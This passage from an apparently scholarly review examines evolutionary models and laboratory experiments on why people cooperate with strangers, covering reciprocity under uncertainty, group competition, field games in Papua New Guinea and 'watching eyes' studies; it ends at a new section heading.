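In a population of tit-for-tat players, a tit-for-two-tats player behaves like everyone else, because everyone always cooperates. The two strategies behave differently once a few suspicious players arrive, who defect in the first round and then copy their partner's last move. Tit-for-tat and a suspicious player take turns defecting against each other, and with the payoffs above, tit-for-tat earns about 9. Tit-for-two-tats overlooks the first defection, so both sides cooperate from the second round and it earns 17. Tit-for-two-tats therefore spreads at the expense of tit-for-tat. But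 once it is common, defecting in the first round usually goes unpunished, and a suspicious player earns 21 against tit-for-two-tats, compared with the 20 that two tit-for-two-tats players each earn together.

With these payoffs, the suspicious strategy then stops spreading at about one player in 18, because two suspicious players who meet defect forever and earn nothing. It does not take over the whole population, as Zefferman writes it does. To eliminate cooperation in the first round, a strategy has to defect in that round but later cooperate with other players who use the same strategy. Zefferman gave his simulated agents such a strategy.

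### Rerunning the simulation with more strategies

Zefferman rebuilt the simulation of Delton and colleagues with their help and ran it at all 750 of their settings. He kept the uncertain cue and the inherited threshold, and changed only what agents could do on either side of the threshold. He also ran every setting with ten partners per lifetime instead of one, because chance has too much influence on the results when agents have only one partner. In the one-partner version, when 90 percent of pairs were one-shot and repeated pairs averaged 100 rounds, 92 percent of agents in a typical generation played only one round. One pair played more than 500 rounds, more than everyone else combined, so whatever those two agents happened to do could spread rapidly through the population.

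Zefferman calls each mix of strategies a treatment. His 2013 preprint, the source of the figures here, has three treatments, and the version he published in 2014 has four.

The preprint's first treatment keeps the original choice between tit-for-tat and constant defection, and one-shot cooperation again evolved at most settings.

The next treatment replaced constant defection with the hesitant strategy that McNally and Tanner proposed. Zefferman names it DIMAS, after the thief in the Bible who repents on the cross. The level of one-shot cooperation was between those in the other two treatments.

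The preprint's last treatment replaces DIMAS with a strategy called hesitant grim. It defects in the first round, cooperates in the second, and then keeps cooperating until its partner defects, after which it always defects. Zefferman also started 5 percent of the population with tit-for-two-tats instead of tit-for-tat. One-shot cooperation nearly disappeared in most settings and fell well below its starting level in all of them. Agents evolved to defect in the first round even when the cue strongly indicated that the pair would meet again.

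Zefferman worked out when a population of tit-for-tat players can resist the alternatives in a simplified case where agents get no cue. Leaving out the cue reduces the 750 settings to 250. This case should be the most favourable to one-shot cooperation, since uncertainty is greatest. P is the share of pairs that are one-shot.

| Strategies competing with tit-for-tat | Tit-for-tat is stable when | Settings where it is stable |
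|---|---|---|
| Always defect | c/b < w(1 − P)/(1 − wP) | about 85 percent |
| DIMAS | c/b < w(1 − P) | 64 percent |
| Hesitant grim and tit-for-two-tats | never | none |

The condition for DIMAS is equivalent to the hesitant player's break-even point described earlier, because w(1 − P) is the chance of a second round. If 90 percent of pairs are one-shot, that chance is below 10 percent, and tit-for-tat is unstable even when the benefit is ten times the cost, the highest value in the simulations.

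The earnings in a pair that is certain to be repeated, again with b = 3, c = 1 and w = 0.9, help explain the bottom row. Against tit-for-tat, hesitant grim earns about 4.5 while another tit-for-tat player would earn 20, so hesitant grim cannot invade until tit-for-two-tats has spread. Tit-for-two-tats replaces tit-for-tat wherever hesitant grim is present, because against hesitant grim it earns 17 and tit-for-tat earns about 0.9. Hesitant grim can then replace tit-for-two-tats, because it earns more against both strategies: 21 rather than 20 against tit-for-two-tats, and 18 rather than 17 against hesitant grim. The difference is 1 in both cases because hesitant grim does not do the first favour, which would reduce its earnings by c.

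Two hesitant grim players who stay together cooperate in every round except the first. If their interaction lasts ten rounds on average, they earn nine tenths of what they would have earned by cooperating throughout. Cooperation therefore survives in this population, but not between players who have just met.

It is less clear that real reciprocators would have been displaced in this way. Agents in the preprint never defect by accident, and hesitant grim never forgives a defection after the first round, so a single slip would end a relationship that tit-for-two-tats would have saved. *Forgiver Triumphs in Alternating Prisoner's Dilemma* (Zagorsky, Reiter and colleagues, 2013) studies a version of the game in which players make errors and take turns to move. It covers every strategy that needs at most two internal states, where a state is roughly one thing to remember. Evolution led to a few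 distinct outcomes, including two in which everyone was uncooperative and one in which an alliance of strategies, led by one called Forgiver, kept cooperation going. Hesitant grim and tit-for-two-tats need three states each, so they were not included. In both studies, repetition can lead to more than one outcome, but errors may favour forgiving players more than Zefferman's results suggest.

However, hesitation also appears outside Zefferman's model. He notes that Axelrod once used a genetic algorithm, a program that breeds and mutates strategies, to find strategies that did well against a sample of the entries in Axelrod's tournament. The evolved strategies that outperformed tit-for-tat all defected on the first move.

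### What the reply concedes

Delton and Krasnow answered in a letter, *An independent replication that the evolution of direct reciprocity under uncertainty explains one-shot cooperation* (2014). It opens with a traveller at an airport who declines to share a scarce taxi with a man in khakis. At a job interview the next day, she discovers that he is the head of the department. Sharing would have been a small sacrifice, and she doesn't get the job because she refused.

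By their account, the first two of the four published treatments reproduce their finding, and one-shot cooperation fails to evolve only in the last two. They say their own model predicts this failure, because in those treatments the best opening move in a long relationship is to defect, even for an agent certain the relationship will be long. An agent therefore loses nothing by mistaking a long relationship for a one-shot encounter. They had already simulated settings where cooperation did not evolve in repeated pairs, and it had not evolved in one-shot pairs either.

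They add that Zefferman wanted to explain cooperation in general. They say they assumed reciprocity, as Fehr, Henrich, Gintis and Boyd also do, and modelled only what uncertainty adds to it.

This is a fair description of the 2011 model, but it is a major concession. It means that long relationships lead to one-shot cooperation only if a bad start does them lasting damage, and nothing in the model gives a reason to believe that it did so in ancestral relationships. The verbal argument emphasises how long those relationships lasted, but length is not enough, because a long and valuable relationship can still recover from a defection in the first round.

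The reply also treats Zefferman's results as another case in which cooperation fails in long relationships. That does not fit hesitant grim, whose players cooperate in every round after the first. Delton and Krasnow therefore have to assume that reciprocators hold a first refusal against a newcomer, but the theorists they cite for support agree only that people reciprocate. In the airport story, the traveller loses the job because the head of department remembers the taxi. If the head of department had not held it against her, refusing would have been the better choice.

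### Learning the local rule

Zefferman argues that the variety of equilibria supports the norm psychology hypothesis. When groups have settled into different patterns, learning the local pattern works better than inheriting a tendency to cooperate with everyone.

To show how cooperative rules could still spread, he gives an example with a benefit eight times the cost, an even mix of one-shot and repeated pairs, and w = 0.5. Without a cue, a group of tit-for-tat players and a group of DIMAS players are both stable. Tit-for-tat players average 10.5 per encounter, while DIMAS players average only 3.5 because they all defect in the first round and only a quarter of encounters reach a second. A lone tit-for-tat player in the DIMAS group would still do worse than her neighbours, so the group cannot easily improve from within. But if the two groups compete for territory or members, the tit-for-tat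 group's higher payoffs give it an advantage, and first-round cooperation can spread with it. Theorists call this equilibrium selection, because competition determines which of the stable patterns spreads.

In this account, an individual in the tit-for-tat group who stops cooperating with strangers does worse as a result, so competition does not have to sustain a trait that harms its bearers.

The argument is weaker on whether learning itself would evolve. The preprint argues this point only verbally, and its simulations contain neither groups nor learners. The local strategy is the best reply to itself by the definition of an equilibrium, so this is not a finding. An agent that had to discover the local rule would make mistakes while learning it, and one that adjusted only its expectations about meeting people again might do nearly as well. The theory also does not extend directly to the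 laboratory, because a rule for dealing with neighbours applies to an anonymous partner only if people treat the game as a case of dealing with neighbours.

### Selection for behaviour, not for belief

The error-management argument often comes with the claim that people have a built-in bias towards believing they will meet a stranger again. Zimmermann and Efferson (2017), in *One-shot reciprocity under error management is unbiased and fragile*, dispute both the bias and the reliability of one-shot cooperation.

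They first argue that the model's general form is so flexible that selection has no definite target until the modeller restricts what agents' minds can be like. The two sets of runs by Delton and colleagues illustrate the difficulty. Suppose an agent's partner has a 16 percent chance of belonging to a repeated pair, and cooperating is worthwhile if the chance is above 12.5 percent. An agent that estimates the chance accurately and cooperates whenever it is above 12.5 percent will cooperate. So will an agent that overestimates the chance at 60 percent but cooperates only when it believes the chance is above 50 percent. Both earn the same amount, so selection cannot favour one over the other.

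Zimmermann and Efferson find that once the modeller adds restrictions, selection produces agents that behave exactly as an unbiased, rational agent would. These agents cooperate with partners who are probably strangers because cooperation has the higher expected payoff, as the break-even formula implies, so no bias is needed to explain their behaviour.

This weakens the theory's account of giving in the laboratory. Error management can explain that giving only if people discount the experimenter's announcement, and on this analysis the model gives no reason why a tendency to discount it should have evolved. Defenders can reasonably reply that people have a built-in expectation of meeting again, which would have produced unbiased behaviour for as long as it was accurate and would look biased only in a laboratory. But that reply goes back to explaining the giving by a mismatch between past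 and present, and the simulations provide no evidence for it. Zimmermann and Efferson also think their results fit poorly with experiments in which images of eyes made people more generous, since an unbiased agent should ignore a picture that cannot affect its earnings.

Zimmermann and Efferson's other objection is that agents in the 2011 model cannot revise their first decision, so one that took its partner for a passing stranger goes on defecting in the fiftieth round, when the judgement is plainly wrong. When they let agents respond to new information about how long the relationship would last, one-shot cooperation no longer evolved reliably. This change differs from Zefferman's, which gave agents other ways of reciprocating, but it works against first-round cooperation for a similar reason. If someone can correct a mistaken judgement when she sees the stranger moving in next door, the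 mistake does little harm, and she has less reason to guard against it in advance. This holds only if the stranger has not found another partner in the meantime.

### Cooperation by degrees

In all of these models, players can only cooperate or defect in each round, but in ordinary life people can cooperate by degrees, such as by sharing a little food or a lot. Efferson, Bernhard and colleagues (2024), in *Super-additive cooperation*, found that reciprocity becomes much more fragile when players can choose any level between full cooperation and none.

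In their game, each player receives an endowment in every round. One player moves first and transfers any part of hers, and the partner receives twice that amount. The partner then transfers back any part of his own endowment, which is also doubled. Each player ends the round with one endowment if both give nothing and two if both give everything.

A strategy consists of an opening transfer and a rule for answering the partner's most recent transfer. Efferson and colleagues distinguish several kinds of rule, and the percentages below are examples of each:

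| Rule | Answer to a partner who gives nothing | Answer to a partner who gives everything | Where two players with this rule end up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Escalating | 20 percent | 100 percent | Both give everything |
| De-escalating | 0 percent | 80 percent | Both give nothing |
| Ambiguous | 30 percent | 70 percent | Both give half |

Between the extremes, a player's response rises linearly with what her partner has just given. An escalating player gives a little more than she received, and a de-escalating player gives a little less. An ambiguous player gives more than a stingy partner and less than a generous one.

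Each simulated population consists of 40 groups of 24 agents, who pair off at random within their group. Repeated pairs play 100 rounds, and Efferson and colleagues left the agents no uncertainty about this in order to give reciprocity its best chance. They simulated 50 populations under each of 936 combinations of assumptions because so little is known about ancestral life.

When players could use only escalating, de-escalating and perfectly matching rules, cooperation evolved and lasted under a wide range of conditions. When they could also use ambiguous rules, escalating players often invaded but never persisted. Raising the number of rounds from 100 to 1,000 made almost no difference, and cooperation stayed very low even when transfers were quadrupled instead of doubled.

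### How drift lets ambiguous players in

The collapse occurs because escalating players differ in ways that do not show while they all cooperate. A cautious escalator gives 20 percent of the endowment after receiving nothing, while an eager one gives 80 percent. When escalators play each other, both types soon give everything, and each player earns two endowments a round. Selection therefore barely favors one type over the other, and their proportions can change by chance, which biologists call drift.

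The cautious and eager escalators differ when a partner holds back. The following calculation is simplified and ignores the first few rounds. Each unit that a player withholds saves her 1. If her partner responds by giving s units less, she loses 2s, because transfers double. Withholding therefore leaves her better off when s is below one half. The cautious escalator cuts his gift by 0.8 for every unit withheld, and the eager one by only 0.2. An ambiguous player with the rule in the table earns about 1.7 endowments a round from the cautious escalator and about 2.2 from the eager one, compared with 2 if she cooperated fully.

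A population of escalators is thus safe as long as its members would react sharply to a partner who gave them too little. But no partner does, so selection doesn't maintain that reaction. According to Efferson and colleagues, a tiny amount of drift is enough to turn a population that can resist ambiguous players into one that cannot.

Ambiguous players do not keep their gains. Two ambiguous players paired together earn only 1.5 endowments each, and de-escalating players exploit them in turn, so the population ends with almost no cooperation. Efferson and colleagues therefore expect few ambiguous reciprocators among living people, which makes the idea hard to test directly. They argue that excluding such strategies from a model would still need to be justified, because a small mutation of an escalating or de-escalating rule is enough to produce one.

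Efferson and colleagues repeated all their simulations with errors of varying size, and cooperation based on repetition alone did no better. Errors could have helped because, if players sometimes gave less than they intended, escalators would find out how their partners reacted, and selection could maintain a sharp response. Mistakes can stabilise cooperation in this way in models of the ordinary prisoner's dilemma. Efferson and colleagues conclude that repeated interactions "merit just as much infamy as group selection". They also see support in the rarity of conventional reciprocal altruism among animals. *Why reciprocity is common in humans but rare in other animals* (Mathew, 2024) took up that puzzle in the same issue of *Nature*.

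This is the most serious of the three challenges, because it applies to cooperation in long relationships and not just to its first round. Its limits are that the simulated agents remember only the partner's last move and cannot leave a partner who gives too little. An ambiguous player earns 2.2 endowments from an eager escalator only because the escalator stays for 100 rounds, even though she receives about 1.4 and other partners would give her 2. If she could leave, the ambiguous player's advantage would be brief. Whether partner choice would rescue reciprocity in this model is an open question.

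### Competition between groups

The main alternative to reciprocity is competition between groups, an idea that goes back to Darwin. A well-known problem with this idea is that migration makes groups alike.

In 2003, Boyd, Gintis, Bowles and Peter Richerson published a model that added punishment to reduce this problem. Someone who helps others gives up the same amount however many people help, but someone who punishes defectors gives up less as defectors become rare, because there are fewer of them to punish. In a group where nearly everyone cooperates, punishers therefore do only slightly worse than cooperators who don't punish. Selection against punishers within the group is weak, and occasional competition between groups can outweigh it.

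Critics objected that punishment can stabilise almost any behaviour, as Boyd and Richerson had themselves shown in 1992, so, like the folk theorem, it leaves open why cooperation should be the result. Guala (2012), in *Reciprocity*, contrasts this "strong" reciprocity with a "weak" form, in which people benefit from long-term cooperation and deter free-riders in ways that require little sacrifice. He questions how far experiments in which players pay to punish can show what sustains cooperation outside the laboratory. Krasnow and Delton argue that the one-shot generosity in their own simulation makes group selection unnecessary.

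Efferson and colleagues also tested group competition without repetition, and it failed almost as badly as repetition without competition. Neighbouring groups sometimes compete, and the winner replaces the loser. Each agent plays once with a member of its own group and once with a member of the neighbouring group, using a separate strategy for each.

Cooperation within groups evolved only when three conditions held together. Migration had to be at the lower of the study's two rates, 8 of 24 agents per generation, or groups became too similar. The richer group had to win contests very reliably. Agents also had to migrate before playing, because those who migrated afterwards took the benefits of their neighbours' generosity with them, leaving a cooperative group with little advantage in the next contest.

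Even a cooperative group that wins may gain little. Its offshoot takes over the loser's neighboring land and is just as cooperative, so if groups stay where they are, the winner's next rival is its own descendant. Most earlier models avoided this by having winners face new opponents each time. Efferson and colleagues point out that evidence of frequent and deadly ancestral warfare would therefore not settle the question. We would also need to know which groups fought each other and who died.

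### Why the two together succeed

When Efferson and colleagues combined 100-round games within groups and competition between groups, cooperation evolved under many conditions where neither had produced it alone. It often evolved with 16 of 24 agents migrating, with groups that never moved, and from an entirely selfish starting population. The main exception was high migration after play, which again removed the gains before they could help the group.

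Repetition already produces groups of escalating players, so competition between groups did not have to create cooperation from nothing. Without that competition, however, these groups do not last. When groups compete, one that has begun to slide towards ambiguous or de-escalating rules is poorer than a neighbour that has not, and is more likely to disappear. Modest differences between groups are enough for this, as they made up only about 4 to 7 percent of all the variation in strategies.

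Agents evolved low opening transfers and de-escalating responses towards the neighbouring group. This was partly due to drift. Games with outsiders were one-shot and contributed little to reproduction, so selection acted only weakly on how an agent would respond to a generous outsider, and that part of the rule drifted to an intermediate value.

The combined model keeps the idea that one-shot cooperation is left over from repeated interaction. Its agents never play a one-shot game with a member of their own group, so the model explains people's generosity to a fellow group member in such a game today by a strategy that evolved in games played a hundred times. Efferson and colleagues accept that a psychology shaped by repeated interaction may be necessary to explain this generosity, but deny that repeated interaction was enough to produce it. Delton and Krasnow could accept this account of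 how reciprocity evolved without changing their argument about uncertainty.

### The experiment in Papua New Guinea

Efferson and colleagues compared their predictions with the behaviour of two horticultural groups in the Western Highlands of Papua New Guinea, the Ngenika and the Perepka. The groups lived about 30 kilometres apart and knew of each other, and nobody remembered any hostilities between them. The researchers chose the region because state institutions have little reach there, so local norms, reciprocity and group loyalties govern most social life. Helen Bernhard, one of the four researchers, had lived in the area for 15 years and speaks the local language.

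The participants played a single round of the game from the model. Each received five kina, about half a good day's wage for an informal labourer. The first player sent between zero and five kina, in whole numbers, and the experimenter doubled the amount. Before learning what the first player had sent, the second player said how much she would return for each of the six possible amounts. The experimenter then applied the choice that matched the amount sent and doubled the return as well. Players knew whether their partner was Ngenika or Perepka, but nothing else about the partner's identity.

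Among first players, 36 had a partner from their own group (an insider) and 37 had one from the other group (an outsider). They sent more to insiders; the odds that a transfer exceeded any given amount were 6.3 times as high for an insider as for an outsider. Among second players, 36 had an insider as partner and 34 an outsider. They returned more when they had received more (odds ratio 2.1), and whatever amount they had received, they returned more to insiders than to outsiders (odds ratio 4.7). On average they gave insiders more than the insiders had sent, and gave outsiders less than the outsiders had sent. The same pattern of escalation within the group and de-escalation outside it evolved in the combined model.

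The differences are large for a sample of this size, and the experiment measures the same rules that the model describes, which is unusual in this literature. But more than one evolutionary history could produce the pattern. When Efferson and colleagues exclude ambiguous strategies, repetition alone produces generous, escalating play. This would predict how people treat insiders, and a psychology of reciprocity that stays dormant with outsiders would explain the rest. When the three favourable conditions hold, group competition alone produces the full pattern, including de-escalation towards outsiders. Only the combined model produces it reliably. The case against the other histories therefore comes from the simulations, and someone who doubts that ambiguous strategies mattered can accept every result from Papua New Guinea and still believe that cooperation evolved through repetition alone.

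Players can also use group membership to judge how likely they are to meet. A Perepka participant will probably have dealings with other Perepka for the rest of her life, and far fewer with people who live 30 kilometres away. Error management therefore predicts more generosity to insiders, whether or not their groups ever fought. Norm psychology predicts the same generosity if participants grew up with a rule of sharing with their own people. The strong local norms and lifelong ties that attracted the researchers to the Western Highlands also make these explanations difficult to tell apart there.

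The working paper *Super-Additive Cooperation* (Efferson, Bernhard and colleagues, 2022) stated that its results were "only consistent with" motives that evolved under both forces together. The published version says, more cautiously, that the results suggest such motives. A better test would separate group membership from the prospect of meeting again, for instance by comparing cooperation with outsiders who come to trade every month and cooperation with members of one's own group who have moved away for good.

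## Laboratory tests of whether people treat one-shot games as repeated ones

In the simulations, agents cooperate with strangers because they cannot rule out meeting them again. If people give money away in laboratories for the same reason, they should give more when something suggests that a partner will return or that somebody is watching. Experimenters can vary both cues, and they can also replace the partner with a computer to measure how much of the apparent generosity comes from players who misunderstood the rules.

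### The prospect of another round

Gächter and Falk (2001), in *Reputation or Reciprocity?*, had 116 students in Vienna play a game modelled on employment. One player, the firm, offers a wage between 20 and 120. The other, the worker, accepts or rejects the offer. A worker who accepts then chooses an effort level between 0.1 and 1. The firm earns (120 − wage) × effort. The worker earns the wage minus a fixed charge of 20 and a cost of effort that rises from 0 at the lowest level to 18 at the highest. At a wage of 60, for example, raising effort from 0.1 to 0.4 costs the worker 4 and increases the firm's earnings from 6 to 24. A worker who wants only money chooses 0.1 at any wage, and a firm that expects this offers barely more than the worker's fixed charge.

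Sixty of the students played ten rounds with a new partner each time. The other 56 kept the same partner for all ten rounds and knew it. No student learned a partner's identity.

Workers repaid higher wages with more effort in both versions. Each additional 10 units of wage went with about 0.07 more effort in the one-shot version and 0.11 more in the repeated one, while firms paid practically the same wages in both. Repetition clearly mattered, but about three fifths of the response to wages remained without it. In the last round of the repeated version, average effort dropped sharply to about the one-shot average of 0.41, which was still above the minimum of 0.1.

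The averages combine different kinds of workers. In the one-shot version, 53 percent reliably gave more effort for higher wages, and 20 percent chose the minimum in most rounds. Among workers with a lasting partner, 48 percent matched effort to wages and still gave more than the minimum in the last round. Another 20 percent matched effort to wages but chose the minimum at the end. Gächter and Falk call these workers imitators, because they behave like reciprocators only while it can bring them higher wages. The imitators plainly understood that no round would follow the last, and the larger group that kept giving had heard the same instructions.

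Some of the students then played another ten rounds under the same rules. If they had put effort into one-shot encounters because of a mistaken expectation that an hour's experience can correct, their effort should have declined. Instead, the link between wages and effort became slightly stronger, with effort rising by about 0.09 for every 10 units of wage. That result may be specific to this game. Gächter and Falk mention an experiment by Kenneth Clark and Martin Sefton in which reciprocal cooperation did decline over ten one-shot prisoner's dilemmas with new partners, and suggest that this was because players could not cooperate by degrees.

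Ernst Fehr and Urs Fischbacher varied whether responders could build a reputation while keeping every encounter one-shot. As Fehr and Henrich describe it, responders played ten ultimatum games against ten different proposers in each of two conditions. Proposers knew nothing about the responder's past in one condition but saw the responder's full record in the other, where rejecting a low offer could therefore bring a better one later. When their record was visible, 82 percent of responders immediately raised the lowest offer they would accept, and none lowered it by a statistically significant amount.

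Public goods games produce a similar gap. In an experiment by Fehr and Gächter in which players could punish each other, members of lasting groups contributed 95 percent of their money, against 60 to 70 percent in one-shot groups. *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* (Pedro Dal Bó and Guillaume Fréchette, 2018) pooled data from many experiments on prisoner's dilemmas that continue with a known probability. Players cooperated more when that probability was high enough to make cooperation an equilibrium, but most players cooperated only when the payoffs made cooperating attractive even to someone quite unsure what the partner would do. People therefore respond to how likely the game is to continue, not just to being told that it is repeated. As critics of reciprocity models had argued on theoretical grounds, long relationships do not make people cooperate automatically.

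### Telling the two situations apart

Fehr and Henrich base their case against the mismatch hypothesis on results like these. They argue that if a disposition were misfiring in one-shot games, players should behave in roughly the same way whether or not another round is likely. Players instead adjust at once, so they evidently know which game they are in. After one-shot games in Fehr's laboratory, participants often complained that it is difficult to establish trust with somebody they deal with only once.

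This is good evidence against a disposition that operates regardless of circumstances, but not against error management, which predicts that people will cooperate less in one-shot games but still cooperate sometimes. The simulated agents of Delton and colleagues also distinguished one-shot from repeated games, and still cooperated in many one-shot pairs. Equal cooperation in both kinds of game, or none in one-shot games, would count against the theory, and Gächter and Falk found neither.

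Fehr and Henrich have a better argument about what people should do when there is no chance of another meeting. They say that ancestral people must often have faced partners they would probably not meet again, and that selection would have favoured those who defected in such cases. Someone who can defect when the chance of another meeting is low should find it even easier when there is no chance. The simulated agents with an evolved threshold did defect when the cue of another meeting was low, and an experimenter's credible promise that there will be no other meeting ought to be a very low cue.

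Delton and colleagues answer that such a promise may compete with other cues, such as signs that the other players belong to one's own community. Students who sign up for the same experiment in the same city are an example. But it also needs explaining why players respond to the experimenter's announcements at all. When Gächter and Falk announced ten rounds with the same partner, the response to wages was about 60 percent stronger than in the one-shot version. Perhaps players start out unsure whether they will meet again, and each announcement shifts their expectation only part of the way. That fits the data, but strong reciprocity fits them just as well, because the experiments do not measure what players expect.

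Fehr and Henrich infer that if a player understands that the game is one-shot, her cooperation cannot be a response suited to repeated games. Hagen and Hammerstein's doubts about the usual models of the mind are relevant here, because the inference fails if one system in her mind understands the rules and another produces the inclination to cooperate. However, this defence makes the mismatch hypothesis harder to test. Fehr and Henrich complain that its supporters rarely specify the hidden mechanism, so anyone who refutes one version is told that another was meant. Almost any result will fit the hypothesis until someone specifies which information reaches which system.

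In a review of books that favour group selection, the psychologist Price makes the more modest point that an act that loses money in an experimental game need not have been disadvantageous in ancestral life. This is true, but it gives no reason to think that reciprocity made the behaviour advantageous.

### Feelings and their price

A defender of the mismatch hypothesis can grant that players understand the game but argue that their anger, guilt and shame might be the same whether or not a partner will ever return. Fehr and Henrich doubt this. They asked 172 students whether they felt angrier when a long-term partner cheated them than when a stranger did, and roughly 80 percent reported far stronger anger at the partner. But the students were recalling or guessing how angry they would feel, and they may think that betrayal by a friend ought to hurt more.

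Experiments in which players pay to act on their feelings are more informative. Fehr, Gächter and Georg Kirchsteiger used a trust-like game in which the first player could pay to reward or punish the second, then raised the price of doing so fivefold. First players immediately rewarded and punished less, before they could have learned to by trial and error. Second players expected this and cooperated less, and first players then cooperated less too.

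Fischbacher, Christina Fong and Fehr changed the ultimatum game by adding responders. One proposer makes a single offer, and two or five responders accept or reject it at the same time. If several accept, a random draw decides which of them gets the money. Offers of 20 percent were rejected with a probability of 0.8 when there was one responder and 0.15 when there were five. Rejecting costs less with five responders, because someone who accepts along with four others has only a one in five chance of being paid. But it also achieves less, because the proposer goes unpunished if anyone else accepts. Responders who believed that all the others would reject a greedy offer were as likely to reject it as responders who faced the proposer alone.

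People stop punishing when it becomes too expensive or cannot succeed, even in games their ancestors never played, so the feelings behind punishment are not blind reflexes. But this does not show why people want to punish. A disposition shaped by repeated dealings should also respond to cost, because the break-even probability rises with the cost of a favour. Punishing an exploiter who will escape anyway also cannot teach him to behave better next time, so someone who expects many future dealings has as little reason to attempt it as a strong reciprocator does.

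Paul Rozin and colleagues gave people some fudge and then offered them more, shaped either as a disc or as feces. Most people refused the feces-shaped piece, although they had watched the experimenter make it from the fudge they had just eaten. Some take this as a model for one-shot cooperation, because people still felt disgusted when they knew the truth. Fehr and Henrich reply that people who have already had some fudge hardly care whether they eat more, and bet that about 20 dollars would change their minds. They did not run the experiment, but their bet is reasonable, and it implies that a misfiring emotion should decide what people do only when little is at stake. That fits small gifts in dictator games much better than it fits the finding that ultimatum game results change little at high stakes.

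Fehr and Henrich also ask why a universal misfire would leave so many players completely selfish. A defender of the misfire account could answer that people differ in how often they expect to meet strangers again. If so, the generous players should be those who have lived where strangers return, but the experiments described here did not collect this information.

### Hiding the choice from the experimenter

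In most laboratory games, players do not know each other, but the researcher who pays them can see what each one did. Elizabeth Hoffman, Kevin McCabe and colleagues (1994), in *Preferences, Property Rights, and Anonymity in Bargaining Games*, prevented the researcher from seeing this. Dictators took an unmarked envelope from a box and opened it in private. Most envelopes held ten one-dollar bills and ten blank slips of paper, and a few held only slips. Each dictator took out whatever mixture of bills and slips she wanted to keep, and sealed the rest for a stranger in another room. An envelope returned with no money did not identify a selfish dictator, because it might have held only slips from the start.

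Under this double-blind procedure, about two thirds of dictators kept all ten dollars, compared with about a fifth in ordinary versions of the game with the same stake. A large part of dictator giving seems to depend on the experimenter being able to see it, which fits the view that people care about their reputation even with someone who has little to do with their lives. It also means that some supposedly anonymous giving was not fully anonymous. The result also counts against the idea that people cannot grasp anonymity, because the players who kept everything had no difficulty believing that nobody could see them.

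This conclusion has two limitations. Gary Bolton, Elena Katok and Rami Zwick (1998) compared levels of anonymity using a different procedure in *Dictator Game Giving* and found no reliable effect. An elaborate procedure with envelopes and blank slips may also suggest to participants that the experimenter expects them to keep the money. Neither limitation explains why about a third of Hoffman's dictators still gave something.

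### Pictures of eyes

A researcher who can see the players' choices is a real observer, so responding to her need not be a mistake. The mismatch hypothesis is often taken to make a stronger prediction, that a sign of being watched will increase generosity even when the player knows it means nothing. Haley and Fessler (2005), in *Nobody's watching?*, tested this in five dictator games with 124 players. Some wore earmuffs, which muffled the sounds of other people. Others played on a computer that displayed stylised eyespots, which did not make the players any more visible to anyone. The earmuffs made no significant difference, but almost twice as many players gave something when the eyespots were on the screen.

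No rational or strategic motive explains such an effect, so it became the most striking evidence that a social instinct can override what players know. Others soon tried to replicate it. In *The watching eyes effect in the Dictator Game*, Nettle, Harper and colleagues (2013) gave 118 students in Newcastle five pounds each and seated them behind a curtain with two envelopes, one for themselves and one for a random student. Posters asking them not to eat or drink showed either a pair of eyes or an institutional logo. Eighty percent of the students gave something when the posters showed eyes, compared with 63 percent when they showed the logo. The average gift did not change. Fewer students kept everything under the eyes, but fewer also gave away more than half (9 percent, compared with 22 percent under the logo), although this second difference just missed statistical significance.

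Nettle and colleagues then combined the seven dictator-game studies published by that time, with 887 players. Images of eyes did not reliably increase the average gift, but they raised the odds of giving something by 39 percent. If 63 percent of people would give without eyes, about 70 percent would give with them. They suggest that eyes may make people behave more alike rather than more generously. That would fit norm psychology better than error management, because someone who feels observed has reason to avoid standing out in either direction.

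Fehr and Schneider (2007), in *Implicit Reputation Cues and Strong Reciprocity*, objected that a dictator has nothing to reciprocate, and that an effect seen in a single game might vanish as players learn. They had 288 participants play ten trust games, each with a new partner. The first player sent 1, 4, 7 or 10 points, which the experimenter quadrupled. The second could return nothing, return the amount sent, or equalise the two players' earnings. Some second players saw eyespots and others a neutral background. In a third version, first players could see how the second player had treated earlier partners, so a good record was worth money. This version is useful because it allows a supposed reminder of reputation to be compared with a real incentive to build one in the same game. The eyespots had no effect on how much second players returned, but a visible record increased it greatly.

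The evidence that images of eyes make people more generous weakened as more experiments were done. *Artificial surveillance cues do not increase generosity* (Northover, Pedersen and colleagues, 2017) reports two meta-analyses, which pool the results of many experiments to estimate an effect. One covered the amount given, in 26 experiments with 2,732 participants, and the other covered the share of people who gave anything, in 27 experiments with 19,512 participants. Neither found a significant difference. Writing for SPSP, a society of social psychologists, Stefanie Northover lists the conditions under which individual experiments had found an effect: only in men, only towards members of one's own group, only when the eyes appeared briefly, only when few people were nearby and, in another study, only when many were. Few of these conditions have appeared in more than one study. The meta-analyses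 did not test them, so one of them may be real, but chance can also produce a list like this when researchers search enough subgroups.

Meta-analyses that cover more kinds of behaviour give the idea more support. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *How do eye cues affect behaviors?*, combined 216 results from 91 articles and found a small but significant effect. An effect of that size would raise a giving rate of 63 percent to about 68 percent. Dear, Dutton and Fox (2019), in *Do 'watching eyes' influence antisocial behavior?*, report that displaying eyes reduced antisocial behaviour by 35 percent across 15 experiments with 2,035 participants. But littering and stealing differ from a game whose rules leave the choice to the player, and a picture of eyes may also work by reminding people that someone disapproves.

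Later tests of generosity have mostly found no effect. Koornneef, Dariel and colleagues (2018), in *Surveillance cues do not enhance altruistic behavior among anonymous strangers*, found none outside the laboratory. *No evidence that a range of artificial monitoring cues influence online donations* also found none, though it tested several kinds of image, including whole faces, which look more like a real observer than isolated eyes do. An online ultimatum experiment, *Revisiting the Watching-Eyes Effect in the Ultimatum Game*, found that images of eyes changed neither proposers' offers nor responders' rejections. One possible reason, raised in *Images of Eyes Enhance Investments in a Real-Life Public Good*, is that players in interactive games concentrate on their partner and overlook the picture. That cannot explain the null results for dictator games and donations, where the recipient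 does nothing.

In *No effect of 'watching eyes'*, Rotella, Sparks and colleagues (2021) had some dictator-game players decide in public, a condition that most studies lack. These players felt more observed but did not give more than the others, and neither did players who saw pictures of eyes. If real publicity has no effect in a sample, finding no effect of pictures in that sample is little evidence about whether pictures can stand in for real observers.

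This result weakens the mismatch hypothesis considerably but does not refute it. Its supporters can no longer point to a cue that is known to be meaningless and reliably increases generosity. The remaining evidence shows that people respond to real observers and real reputations, which every theory in this dispute predicts. The hypothesis could still be true if the social instinct responds to richer information than a drawing on a screen, such as voices in the corridor or the fact that everyone in the room attends the same university. The result fits Zimmermann and Efferson's version of error management, in which unbiased agents ignore pictures that cannot affect their earnings.

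### Playing against computers

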